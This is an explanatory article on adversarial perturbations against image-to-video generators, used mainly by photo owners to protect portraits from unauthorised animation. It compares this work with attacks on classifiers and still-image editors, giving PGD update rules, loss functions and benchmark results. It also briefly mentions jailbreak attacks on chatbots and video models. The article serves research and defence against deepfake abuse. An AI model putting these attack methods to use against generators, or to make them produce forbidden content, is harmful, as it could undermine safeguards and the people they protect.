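# Adversarial attacks on image-to-video generation, compared with attacks on classifiers and still-image models

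## Image-to-video models and adversarial perturbations

An image-to-video (I2V) model takes a still image, usually with a text prompt, and generates a short video that starts from that image or preserves what it depicts. Given a portrait and the prompt "she turns to the window and laughs", it generates a few seconds of footage in which a person with that face turns and laughs. Animators and film-makers use these models in their work, but anyone can also use them on a downloaded photograph of a stranger.

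An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. Most machine learning research treats such perturbations as a threat to the model, but researchers who work on image-to-video (I2V) models have mostly studied them as protection. The owner of a photograph adds a nearly invisible perturbation before posting it, in the hope that anyone who later tries to animate the photograph will get a broken clip. Following one photograph through a model shows how this could work and why it is hard.

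### From photograph to clip

The survey *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (Wang, Pan et al., 2026) defines the task as learning a conditional distribution $p_\theta(V \mid I, \tau, c)$. This is the probability of each possible video $V$ given the source photo $I$, an optional prompt $\tau$ and any further controls $c$, such as a soundtrack or a camera path. Generation starts from random noise, so two runs on the same photo and prompt give different videos. A useful perturbation therefore has to spoil most of the videos the model might generate from a photo, whatever the prompt.

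Alibaba's Wan models are a good worked example because *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025) describes their design in detail. This example uses a source photo of 1280 by 720 pixels and a clip of 81 frames, which lasts about five seconds at 16 frames a second.

Uncompressed, that clip holds about 224 million colour values, too many for the model to work on directly. The model instead works on a smaller representation, the latent, and a network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) converts video into latents and back. Wan's VAE divides height and width by eight and time by four, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position. That leaves 21 time slices of 90 by 160 positions, or about 4.8 million numbers. The first slice covers only the first frame, and each later slice covers four frames. This kind of VAE is called 3D because it compresses time as well as space, and causal because each slice depends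 only on its own frames and earlier ones. CogVideoX, another open model, also uses a 3D causal VAE, according to the survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025).

The VAE takes a video as input, but the source photo is a single frame. Wan therefore adds 80 blank frames, encodes the whole sequence, and attaches a mask that marks the first frame as given and the others as still to be generated. The photo also enters the model through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which converts it into features that describe its overall content. *Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026) calls these two routes the spatial-temporal stream and the semantic stream. Anyone designing a perturbation has to account for both, since damage to one can leave the other intact. In the spatial-temporal stream, the effect of a perturbation also tends to fade over the later frames.

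Next comes the removal of noise. In training, the Wan Team mixed the latent of a real video, $x_1$, with random noise $x_0$ of the same size:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

(Here $t$ measures how much of the noise has been removed, not time in the clip.) The network learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the video. To generate a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and takes small steps along the predicted direction, typically some tens of them. Many other diffusion models predict the noise itself, and their training minimises the squared error of that prediction, called the denoising loss. Several attacks instead search for a photo that maximises this loss, so that the network predicts badly.

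At each of these steps, the network receives, for each position in the latent, 16 numbers from the partly denoised video, 16 from the encoded photo and four from the mask. It also receives the prompt and the CLIP features. The photo therefore influences every step, but so does any input that might correct for damage to it.

The network splits the latent into small patches and represents each one as a token. Wan's patches are two positions wide and two high, which gives 75,600 tokens for the clip, including 3,600 in the first frame's slice. Through attention, each token draws information from other parts of the video.

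A toy case shows how. Suppose the source photo consists of just two tokens, one for a face and one for the wall behind it, and the network is working on a token that will become part of a cheek later in the clip. From the cheek token the network computes a *query*, a list of numbers that expresses what it is looking for. From each photo token it computes a *key*, which expresses what that token depicts, and a *value*, which holds the appearance features it can pass on. It then compares the query with each key. Say the scores are 2 for the face and 0 for the wall. A standard formula (the softmax) turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the cheek token receives 0.88 of the face's value plus 0.12 of the wall's. It ends up looking like skin. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *LETHE*, state the general rule, which for a later token $m$ and photo tokens $i$ comes to

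$$s_{mi} = \frac{q_m \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{mi} = \frac{e^{s_{mi}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{mj}}}, \qquad r_m = \sum_i w_{mi}\,v_i$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of the query, $s$ the scores, $w$ the weights and $r_m$ what the later token receives. In a real model each token spreads its attention over the entire sequence, and the network repeats the operation in every layer.

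Once the noise is gone, the VAE's decoder expands the latent into 81 frames. In LTX-Video, an open model from Lightricks, the decoder also carries out the last step of noise removal.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Two designs for the noise-removing network matter here, because a perturbation that works on one may do little to the other.

The older design is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again. The usual example is Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), which Stability AI released in November 2023. *Stable Video Diffusion* (Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues, 2023) adds layers that act along time to the still-image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each block of such a network first processes every frame separately, then exchanges information between the same position in different frames. SVD's image-to-video version takes no text prompt.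 It receives the photo's CLIP features in place of text features, and every frame gets its own copy of the photo with some noise mixed in. Wan instead supplies the photo once, followed by blank frames. SVD generates clips of 14 or 25 frames, and its VAE does not compress time.

SVD is in large part a still-image model with extra layers, so perturbations designed for still-image models had a fair chance of working against it. Much of the early work on video protection attacked SVD or its relatives, so it provides limited evidence about current models.

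The newer design is the diffusion transformer (DiT), which drops the shrinking and expanding and passes the tokens through a stack of attention layers. *CogVideoX* appeared in August 2024, LTX-Video in late 2024, and Wan in early 2025. These models use full attention across space and time, so a token for a cheek in the last second can draw directly on any part of the first frame. CogVideoX places the prompt in the same sequence as the video tokens, while Wan keeps it separate and lets the video tokens draw on it through cross-attention, in which the keys and values come from the text. Wang and colleagues describe DiTs as increasingly dominant in I2V generation.

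None of these four is still among the leading models. Arena (2026), a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, put Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash first on 1 December 2026 with a rating of 1,510. Kling 4.0 followed at 1,498, then MiniMax H3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 at 1,495 each, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 at 1,483. Wan 2.2, which papers on protection often test, was 46th of 51. In a second ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which covers clips with sound, MiniMax H3, FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 were within two points of one another at the top, well inside the margin of error.

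MiniMax H3 is relevant here because the company published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. The Decoder reports in *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* that the model has 33 billion parameters and generates clips of four to 15 seconds. MiniMax held back the module for 2K resolution and the component that prepares prompts and reference material. Among other open models, Artificial Analysis ranks two versions of Cosmos3 next after H3 for silent clips, and its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* lists two open successors to LTX-Video, LTX-2 from October 2025 and LTX-2.3 from March 2026. Researchers with the necessary hardware can therefore access a model close to the frontier.

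### Computing a perturbation

A digital photo stores three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. A perturbation's budget is the most that any of these values may change, written as a fraction of 255. Most work on I2V uses 16/255, so a value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136. A 1280 by 720 photo has about 2.8 million such values, and the attack may change all of them at once.

The standard way to choose the changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). One first picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. The gradient of the loss gives, for every colour value in the photo, the direction in which a slight change would raise it. PGD moves every value a small fixed amount in its own direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, give the update in a form equivalent to

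$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{(x,\eta)}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{k})\right)\right)$$

where $x$ is the original photo, $x^k$ the photo after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ the sign of the gradient and $\Pi$ the pull back into the budget $\eta$.

If the step size is two levels and the gradient is always positive, the pixel value of 120 climbs to 122, 124 and so on, reaching 136 after eight steps. A ninth step would raise it to 138, but the projection returns it to 136. If the gradient changes sign during the climb, the value starts to fall. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum the image format allows.

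That version of the attack increases a loss. An attack can also steer the model towards a chosen failure, such as the latent of a blank video, by using gradient descent to minimize the distance to that target.

The natural loss for a perturbation is the difference between the video generated from the perturbed photo and the video generated from the original, but computing its gradient requires an enormous amount of memory because it means backpropagating through the decoder and every denoising step. The Wan Team put the activations from training their 14-billion-parameter model at over 8 terabytes for a sequence of a million tokens, and this figure grows in proportion to sequence length. At that rate, a single pass over the 75,600 tokens above would take roughly 600 gigabytes without memory-saving techniques. Designers of perturbations therefore target something closer to the photo: the latent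 that the VAE produces, the denoising loss at one step, or the attention inside particular layers. Each is a proxy for damage to the video, and a perturbation can do very well on the proxy while leaving the video largely undamaged.

### Who is attacking whom

The word "attack" causes some confusion in the I2V literature because the person who computes the perturbation is usually the photo's owner, and the adversary is whoever animates the photo without permission. In the older literature, an attacker perturbs an input and the model's operator defends the model. A perturbation that an owner adds to protect a photo is called a *protective perturbation*, though some papers call it immunization or cloaking. The techniques are the same, but a model that is robust to perturbations is now a problem for the photo's owner.

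The worry behind this work is that an invented video of a real person, with invented words and actions, can look convincing. Li, Xing and colleagues cite Kamachee, Casper and colleagues' *Video deepfake abuse* (December 2025), which links patterns of misuse to the choices that companies make. Faces are the main concern, though artists also have an interest in keeping their work out of such models. (A separate line of research tries to make video generators produce forbidden content, for example with specially worded prompts.)

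Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) formalize the contest between a photo's owner and an adversary in *IPV-Bench*. The owner releases a photo $x' = x + \delta$, where no entry of the perturbation $\delta$ exceeds the budget, and wants the videos made from it to differ as much as possible from those made from the clean photo. The adversary sees only $x'$ and doesn't know how the owner made it. Before generating a video, the adversary may process the photo to remove the perturbation, which is called purification. This can be as simple as resaving the file as a JPEG, and it will often happen by accident because sites that host photos compress them.

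The owner's options depend heavily on how much they know about the model. In a *white-box* setting, the owner can compute gradients through the same model the adversary will use. This requires the weights, which are available for Wan 2.1 and SVD. Seedance is a *black box* because it is available only through ByteDance's service, where the owner can submit photos and view the clips but cannot compute gradients. The owner then has to compute the perturbation on another model, the *surrogate*, and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the model the adversary picks.

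Papers on protection tend to give their white-box results first, which show the best case. In practice, a photo's owner doesn't know which model, prompt or random noise an adversary will use, and can't revise the perturbation once copies are in circulation. The adversary can try again with another seed or wait for a newer model. The strength of a transfer claim also depends on which models were tested. Li, Xing and colleagues, for example, computed perturbations on Wan 2.1 and tried them on four other models, two of which share Wan 2.1's architecture. Success on those two is much weaker evidence of transfer than success on SVD or LTX-Video, which they also tested.

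### Measuring the damage

A protective perturbation should do little to the photo and a lot to the video, so evaluations need scores for both.

For the photo, the commonest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which comes from the average squared change in the colour values:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means less damage. If every value in a photo moved by the full 16 levels, the PSNR would be about 24. With the budget fixed at 16/255, Li, Sheng and colleagues measured 35.1 for photos protected with I2VGuard and 27.1 for those protected with Mist. These figures correspond to typical changes of about 4.5 and 11 levels, so perturbations with the same nominal budget can alter a picture by quite different amounts. A second score, LPIPS, compares the original and protected images using the features of a trained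 vision network, which tracks human judgement better than raw pixel differences do. An LPIPS of zero means no difference; I2VGuard scored 0.09 and Mist 0.36.

Many papers evaluate the video with VBench, a set of automatic scores covering 16 aspects of quality. Li, Sheng and colleagues use six of them: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, temporal flickering, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. They also use the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares whole sets of clips. Some VBench scores need careful handling. A clip in which nothing moves has a perfectly consistent subject and no flicker, so a perturbation that freezes the video, arguably a success for the owner, can raise those scores.

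Optical flow helps with that problem by estimating how far each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. A low average means the clip is nearly static. Blattmann and colleagues used optical flow to remove static clips from SVD's training data. Li, Sheng and colleagues used it, along with a measure of how much the content drifts between frames, to choose 150 photos that produce lively videos, where a loss of motion would be noticeable.

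When the photo is of a person, the most direct test of protection is whether the video still looks like them. Identity similarity (ISM) measures this with a face-recognition network, which converts each face into a list of numbers. ISM is the cosine similarity between the lists for the generated face and the original, averaged over the frames, and a lower score means stronger protection. A score should be compared with the score for unprotected photos, which varies by video model. Using the same unprotected photos and recognition network, Li, Xing and colleagues measured 0.82 for clips from Wan 2.1 and 0.66 for clips from CogVideoX. An ISM of 0.6 would therefore be a substantial drop for Wan 2.1 but hardly any for CogVideoX.

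## Why robustness research concentrated on image classifiers

The result of an attack on an image classifier needs hardly any interpretation. A classifier takes a photo and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck", and every test photo comes with its correct label, so an adversarial perturbation either pushes the classifier to a wrong label or fails to. Scores for protected videos always need some interpretation, whether they measure motion, picture quality or likeness. Many of the techniques that now protect photos from video generators grew out of research on the much simpler problem of attacking classifiers.

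### A correct label and a shared test

Spammers evaded text filters in the early 2000s, but the modern literature dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint to see could make a neural network misclassify a photo with high confidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that such changes often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also works on another trained separately.

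In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single PGD step as large as the budget allows. Madry and colleagues (2017) made the many-step version standard, and used it for defence as well as attack. They trained a classifier to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

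where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $x$ a training photo, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from perturbed photos. This is adversarial training, still the most widely studied defence. Both halves of the problem depend on $y$, the correct label.

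Labels also make it easy to score classifiers. *RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, set up a public leaderboard that tests every defended classifier with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test photos that the classifier still labels correctly despite all four attacks, which must stay within a set budget. The best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, and a budget of 8/255.

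On an early version of RobustBench, with entries up to late 2020, an ordinary network labelled 94.78% of clean photos correctly and 0.00% of perturbed ones. Madry and colleagues' network labelled 44.04% of the perturbed photos correctly, and the top entry 65.87%. Four published defences scored below 2%, including one from a leading conference that year. These four results are perhaps the best argument for a shared test, because someone who read only those papers might well have believed that the defences worked.

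Progress since then has been slow. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still found it at the top of the 98 models on that leaderboard. The record-holder mislabels about 6 in every 100 clean photos, compared with 0.5 for the best undefended classifier, and the attacks make it mislabel roughly another 18. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to protect a photograph, because years of work on defence have not made even small classifiers immune to attacks that use half the budget of most I2V papers. But AutoAttack has full access to the classifier, and a photo's owner rarely has such access to the model they want to disrupt.

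Testing a classifier also takes little compute. A CIFAR-10 photo is only 32 pixels square, and labelling it takes one pass through the network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which presents an attack that alters just a few pixels, used 1,000 or 2,000 photos for each CIFAR-10 model and allowed 10,000 iterations or queries per attack, for up to 20 million tries per model. Nine of the models came from RobustBench. Comparing the attacks only required counting successes. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where its rival failed, and the rival succeeded in 263 where the new attack failed. Such a clean comparison is hard to imagine for video, where generating one clip takes tens of passes through a network with billions of parameters, and someone must then decide whether the clip is broken.

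Protective perturbations also targeted recognition models first. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) altered portraits to defeat face-recognition services, and success again depended on whether the service identified the person correctly. Protections against still-image generators came next, and PhotoGuard (2023) was an early example.

### How much of this carries over to video

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field has moved from well-defined problems it could not solve to ones that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They focus mainly on language models. An attacker who wants a chatbot to produce "harmful" text has no formula for harm and no natural limit on what to type, and can't adjust the text in small, continuous steps because it comes in discrete pieces. Researchers often use a second language model to judge the results, but such judges make mistakes.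 They may, for example, count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Companies also update the best models without notice, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat a month later.

Some of these reasons apply to I2V and some clearly don't. Rando and colleagues explain that classifier researchers bounded the perturbation because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would prove nothing. A photo's owner has an equally good reason to bound it, because the posted photo must still look right. The perturbation can also still be found by following gradients, because colour values, unlike words, can change by small amounts. The obstacles to that search are memory and the need for a stand-in loss.

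Defining success is where their argument bites. Zhang and colleagues write the goal of every protective perturbation as

$$F(g(\tilde{x})) \ne y$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the protected photo, $g$ whatever the adversary does to it first, $F$ the unwanted system, and $y$ the output that system is meant to obtain. For a face-recognition service, $y$ is a name. For a video generator there is no single $y$. Thousands of different clips would count as good animations of the same portrait, and a clip can fail by freezing, by dissolving into noise, by ignoring the prompt or by showing somebody else's face. Owners will disagree about which of these is good enough. A woman who fears a fake sex video may be content if the face is no longer hers, while an illustrator may want the whole clip to be unusable.

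A fixed threshold on identity similarity gives tests of video generators a yes-or-no result, like a classifier's label, by determining whether the generated face still matches the photo owner's. The results are easy to count and compare, but they measure only the face, and a friend of the victim may recognise someone whom the face-recognition network does not. An ordinary classifier also gives the same answer to the same photo every time, while a video generator's output varies by chance, so a fair test needs several clips per photo and several prompts.

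Repeatability is a problem for research on services such as Seedance, but hardly for research on Wan 2.1, because anyone can keep a copy of its weights. Image-to-video (I2V) generation therefore falls somewhere between classifiers and chatbots. Researchers can still use bounded, gradient-based attacks, as they do on classifiers, but they no longer have a simple way to judge whether an attack succeeded.

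### Attacks on time in video recognition

Researchers attacked video classifiers long before models could generate much video. These classifiers label the action in a clip, such as "soccer juggling" or "baby crawling". The input has a time dimension but the output is still a label, so the test used for image classifiers works unchanged. By 2019, some attacks concentrated their noise on a few key frames, and a 2021 attack perturbed only one frame.

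*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, ICCV 2023) presents the clearest attack on a video's consistency over time. A neural network represents neighbouring frames of a real video similarly, and the attack tries to make those representations differ. It adds a sequence of 32 different noise patterns, $\delta^1$ to $\delta^{32}$, to the frames of a clip in order, and repeats the sequence if the clip is longer. The perturbation is universal, meaning that every video gets the same 32 patterns.

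They needed no video model to compute it. They took a still photo $x$ from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and made copies of it with different noise patterns, which together form a pretend video of a motionless scene. They then adjusted each pattern, within a budget of 16/255, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\eta_k),\,F(x+\delta^n)\big) + \sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}} \mathrm{Sim}\big(F(x+\delta^n),\,F(x+\delta^{n+j})\big)$$

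Here $F$ gives the features that an image classifier computes from a picture, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity between two sets of features. The first sum makes the features of the perturbed photo differ from those of the original, with random noise $\eta_k$ added to keep the patterns from becoming too specialised. The second makes the features of each perturbed copy differ from those of the two copies before it and the two after it. The 32 copies look almost the same to a person, but the features the network computes from them resemble those of unrelated pictures.

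Kim and colleagues tested the patterns on six video classifiers. On UCF-101, a set of clips in 101 action classes, the models mislabelled 52% of perturbed clips on average, against 30% for a comparable attack without the term for time. On the larger Kinetics-400 set, the figures were 79% and 66%. The UCF-101 result is more informative, because the classifiers already got about 29% of clean Kinetics clips wrong, compared with 10% for UCF-101, and the paper's definition of success doesn't exclude those clips. In another test, adding a comparison between neighbouring frames helped more than using the same computation for extra random noise, which is fairly direct evidence that disrupting how frames relate over time has an effect that random noise does not.

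In the same experiments, an attack that worked on one video classifier often failed on others. When the team used an older method to compute a perturbation on one of the six classifiers, it fooled that classifier on 97% of UCF-101 clips but fooled the other five on an average of only 34%. The team's own patterns, computed without any video classifier, reached 55% on those five.

This method probably won't carry over to I2V, though. Kim and colleagues could put different noise on every frame because the video already existed. The owner of a photograph controls only that picture, and the model generates every later frame. To make those frames inconsistent, the owner has to perturb the photograph in a way that causes the model to generate the inconsistency. The one-frame attack of 2021 is more similar, but the classifier still received the rest of the clip as input.

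### Two sources of confusion

In the recognition literature, "image-to-video attack" means computing a perturbation on an image model and using it against a video model, so a search for the phrase will turn up papers unrelated to animating photographs. Wei and colleagues named their 2022 method I2V, for "Images to Videos", and it was the comparable attack that Kim and colleagues outperformed.

The usage has continued beyond video classifiers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call their method I2V-MLLM in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*. It perturbs a video so that chatbots that accept video give wrong answers about it, and it computes the perturbation on a chatbot that handles only still images. With BLIP-2 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on average across four video chatbots. Because the chatbots answer in free text, another language model,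 GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. Rando and colleagues distrust this kind of judge, though comparing a short answer with a known correct one is much easier than judging harm.

*ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) can be confusing for a different reason. It attacks a video classifier, and the phrase "video diffusion-based" in its title refers to the tool used for the attack. That tool is Stable Diffusion, a still-image model rather than a video generator, which Gao and colleagues run on the frames of an existing clip. They convert each frame into a latent, adjust the latents during noise removal to push the classifier towards a wrong label, and decode the result into a new clip. They set no pixel budget, so the attack can make larger changes as long as these look natural. To keep the frames consistent, they merge similar tokens across frames.

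That last step has the opposite aim from a protective perturbation, which a photo's owner adds to make the generated video incoherent. Gao and colleagues want a smooth, believable video that a classifier mislabels. Both methods need a lot of memory, which Gao and colleagues reduce by computing gradients for one noise-removal step at a time.

### Why work on I2V started late

There are four common explanations for the late start, and they aren't equally good.

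The most convincing explanation is the lack of open-weight video models. Stable Video Diffusion, the usual early target, only appeared in November 2023, ten years after Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers. VGMShield, one of the first protections for I2V, was designed around Stable Video Diffusion. But the lack of open weights explains the late start better than it explains the gaps that remained. CogVideoX, an open-weight diffusion transformer, came out in August 2024, and nineteen months later, in March 2026, Vu and colleagues wrote that the effect of protections on diffusion transformers was still largely unexplored.

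Hardware accounts for some of the delay. Vu and colleagues put the memory needed by attention-based protections such as I2VGuard and Vid-Freeze at 60 to 80 GB, far more than an ordinary graphics card has. DORMANT, a protection against models that animate a person from a sequence of poses, needs cards of that size too. This keeps out students and hobbyists, who did a lot of the early work on classifiers with modest equipment, and it makes testing each extra model or prompt more expensive. University and company laboratories can still rent such cards, so the memory requirement probably limits use more than research, since few people will rent a data-centre GPU to protect personal photos.

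The lack of a shared benchmark is a fairly weak explanation for the focus on classifiers. IPV-Bench, the first benchmark for I2V protection, only arrived in 2026, but classifier research also grew for its first seven years without RobustBench. Carlini (2018), a guide to the subject last updated in November 2019, already linked to a list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. A missing benchmark does let weak methods look strong, as the four defences did until a common test showed they had almost no robust accuracy.

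Researchers cannot compute perturbations on closed commercial systems, but they can compute them on open models and try them on the closed ones. The cost, the services' filters and their unannounced updates make these tests awkward.

### How unexplored is "relatively unexplored"?

Papers on I2V protection usually describe the subject as underexplored, but this means little by itself because researchers say it about many subjects. Gao and colleagues said that diffusion-based attacks on video were seldom explored, and Huang and colleagues said the same of attacks that transfer between video chatbots. The number of papers is a better measure of how much a subject has been studied.

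Nicholas Carlini kept a running list of adversarial-example papers until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries. A group at Waseda University in Japan now continues it automatically, according to the university's *New pages*, and had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026, about eight a day. By comparison, there were nine main protections for image-to-video (I2V) generation up to October 2026: VGMShield, DORMANT, I2VGuard, Vid-Freeze, Anti-I2V, Immune2V, Anti-Prompt, LETHE and I2V-DETACH. That is little more than one day's additions to the list. There are surely others, but even five times as many would make up less than 0.3% of the list's total.

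The comparison somewhat overstates the size of the older field, because the list extends beyond classifiers and images to jailbreaks of chatbots, poisoned training data and attacks on malware detectors. A text classifier selects the new entries and sometimes includes an irrelevant paper, such as one on protecting websites from malicious database queries. The list also contains other kinds of work on I2V, including TempJail, a jailbreak attack on I2V models from August 2026. Adjusting for all of this would not come close to closing the gap, which is more than a thousand to one.

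Few papers study attacks on image-to-video generation, so it is fair to call the subject "relatively unexplored". More papers won't necessarily fix the shortage of independent tests, because each team can keep choosing its own photos, prompts and competing methods. Bunzel counted 186 defended classifiers across four RobustBench leaderboards, all tested against the same attacks, while IPV-Bench covers five protections on four video models.

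Tests on commercial systems are even scarcer, and this is not unique to I2V. Zhang and colleagues surveyed protective perturbations of every kind, from face cloaks to defences against image editing. They separated laboratory results from tests on systems that the researchers don't control, and found little evidence beyond controlled benchmarks for any kind of protection. This gap is probably the most serious one for the owner of a photograph, because someone who wants to animate a stranger's portrait is more likely to use a website than to download Wan 2.1. Testing another protection only on open models would provide little evidence of whether it works on such a website.

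## PhotoGuard and other attacks on still-image editing

Open models could edit a stranger's photograph before they could animate one. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, lets a user keep the face from a photo and replace everything around it with a scene described in words. Most of the losses that researchers now use to attack image-to-video (I2V) models first appeared in work on this kind of editing.

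Similar attacks existed before diffusion models became dominant. *Markpainting* (2021) describes perturbations against inpainting models, which fill in a missing region of a picture, and shows that an attacker can choose what appears in the gap. It also reports that the effect depended on the model's architecture and that simple processing of the picture weakened it, two problems that kept recurring in later work.

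### PhotoGuard's two attacks

PhotoGuard was the first protection against image editing with diffusion models. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues introduced it in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). They accepted that nobody can prevent malicious editing altogether, since anyone skilled with Photoshop can do it by hand, so they aimed to make it harder to do with diffusion models. They tested two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

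The *encoder attack* targets the variational autoencoder (VAE). Stable Diffusion's VAE turns a 512 by 512 photo, which has about 786,000 colour values, into a latent of about 16,000 numbers. The attack picks a target latent $z_{\text{target}}$, such as that of a plain grey image, and looks for the perturbation that brings the photo's latent closest to it:

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \left\| \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \right\|_2^2$$

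where $\mathcal{E}$ is the VAE's encoder, $x$ the photo and $\eta$ the budget. A person still sees the original photo, but the denoising network receives something closer to a grey rectangle. Salman and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of which takes one pass through the encoder and one back. The attack never runs the denoising network, which makes it fairly cheap.

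PhotoGuard's encoder attack does not stop the model from following the prompt. In the main example, someone takes a photo of two men watching tennis, keeps the heads and asks the model for a wedding. With the attack applied to the photo, the model still produces two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws.

The *diffusion attack* tries to stop this by targeting the finished picture:

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \left\| f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}} \right\|_2^2$$

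Here $f$ is the entire editing process, including the prompt, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is the image it should produce, again something like plain grey. In the tennis example, the wedding suits disappear. But computing the gradient means backpropagating through every denoising step, and the team's edits took 100 steps each. Their largest graphics card, with 40 GB of memory, didn't have enough for this, so they backpropagated through only a few steps, which made this direct attack on the output an approximation even for still images.

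The PhotoGuard team compared edits of protected photos with edits of the same photos unprotected, 60 edits in all. On SSIM, a similarity score on which 1 means identical pictures, random noise of the same strength scored 0.75, the encoder attack 0.58 and the diffusion attack 0.50. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which rises as two sets of pictures become less alike, was 83 for random noise, 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for the diffusion attack. These scores measure how much the edits changed, but a changed edit may still be convincing. The team also searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of each original and reused it for the protected copy. This control keeps chance out of the comparison, but a real adversary can try as many seeds as they like.

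Ozden, Kara and colleagues (2024), in *DiffVax*, repeated the comparison on 75 photos of people and found a much smaller effect. Random noise scored 0.585 on SSIM, PhotoGuard's encoder attack 0.565 and its diffusion attack 0.523. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PhotoGuard, because they were promoting a rival method and their random noise was more visible than PhotoGuard's perturbations. Still, the encoder attack's effectiveness seems to depend a good deal on the choice of photos and masks. In their tests, the encoder attack took about three and a half minutes per photo and 9 GB of memory, and the diffusion attack about 15 minutes and 15 GB.

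Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering a photo might disable the perturbation, and that a future model might ignore it. To address the second problem, they proposed a policy under which companies that develop these models would offer a service for protecting photos and train each new model to fail on photos that carry the older perturbations. The perturbations would then work reliably on new models, but only if every developer whose model an adversary might choose cooperated.

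### Protecting a style or a face from fine-tuning

Artists also worry that someone will collect a few of their pictures, adapt a model to them, and generate any number of new pictures in the same style. Two common ways to do this are *textual inversion*, which learns a new "word" for the style or object without changing the model's weights, and *DreamBooth*, which retrains the model itself. To prevent either, a perturbation has to spoil what the model learns from several pictures, rather than one edit of one picture.

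AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) present in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, starts from the idea of making a picture improbable. A diffusion model implicitly gives every picture a probability, and a perturbation could try to lower it. Nobody can compute that probability in practice, so AdvDM instead raises the denoising loss, the error that the model was trained to reduce:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,n} \left\| n - n_\theta(x'_t,\, t) \right\|_2^2$$

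where $x'_t$ is the latent of the perturbed picture after the addition of random noise $n$ at noise level $t$, and $n_\theta$ is the network's guess at that noise. Each PGD step draws a fresh $t$ and $n$. It therefore needs one pass through the denoising network instead of a whole chain of them, and 40 steps took about six seconds per picture. There is a gap in the theory, because the denoising loss is only an upper bound on how improbable the picture is (on the negative logarithm of its probability, to be exact). Raising a ceiling doesn't necessarily raise whatever is underneath it, so the case for AdvDM rests on its experiments.

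Liang and colleagues got encouraging results when they applied textual inversion to photos of aeroplanes and compared the generated pictures with the originals. The FID was 54 without protection and barely changed at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but it rose to 117 at 4/255 and 186 at 8/255. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255 raised it only to 240.

Mist combines AdvDM's loss with an encoder attack. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, maximised

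$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(x+\delta) - \left\| \mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) \right\|_2$$

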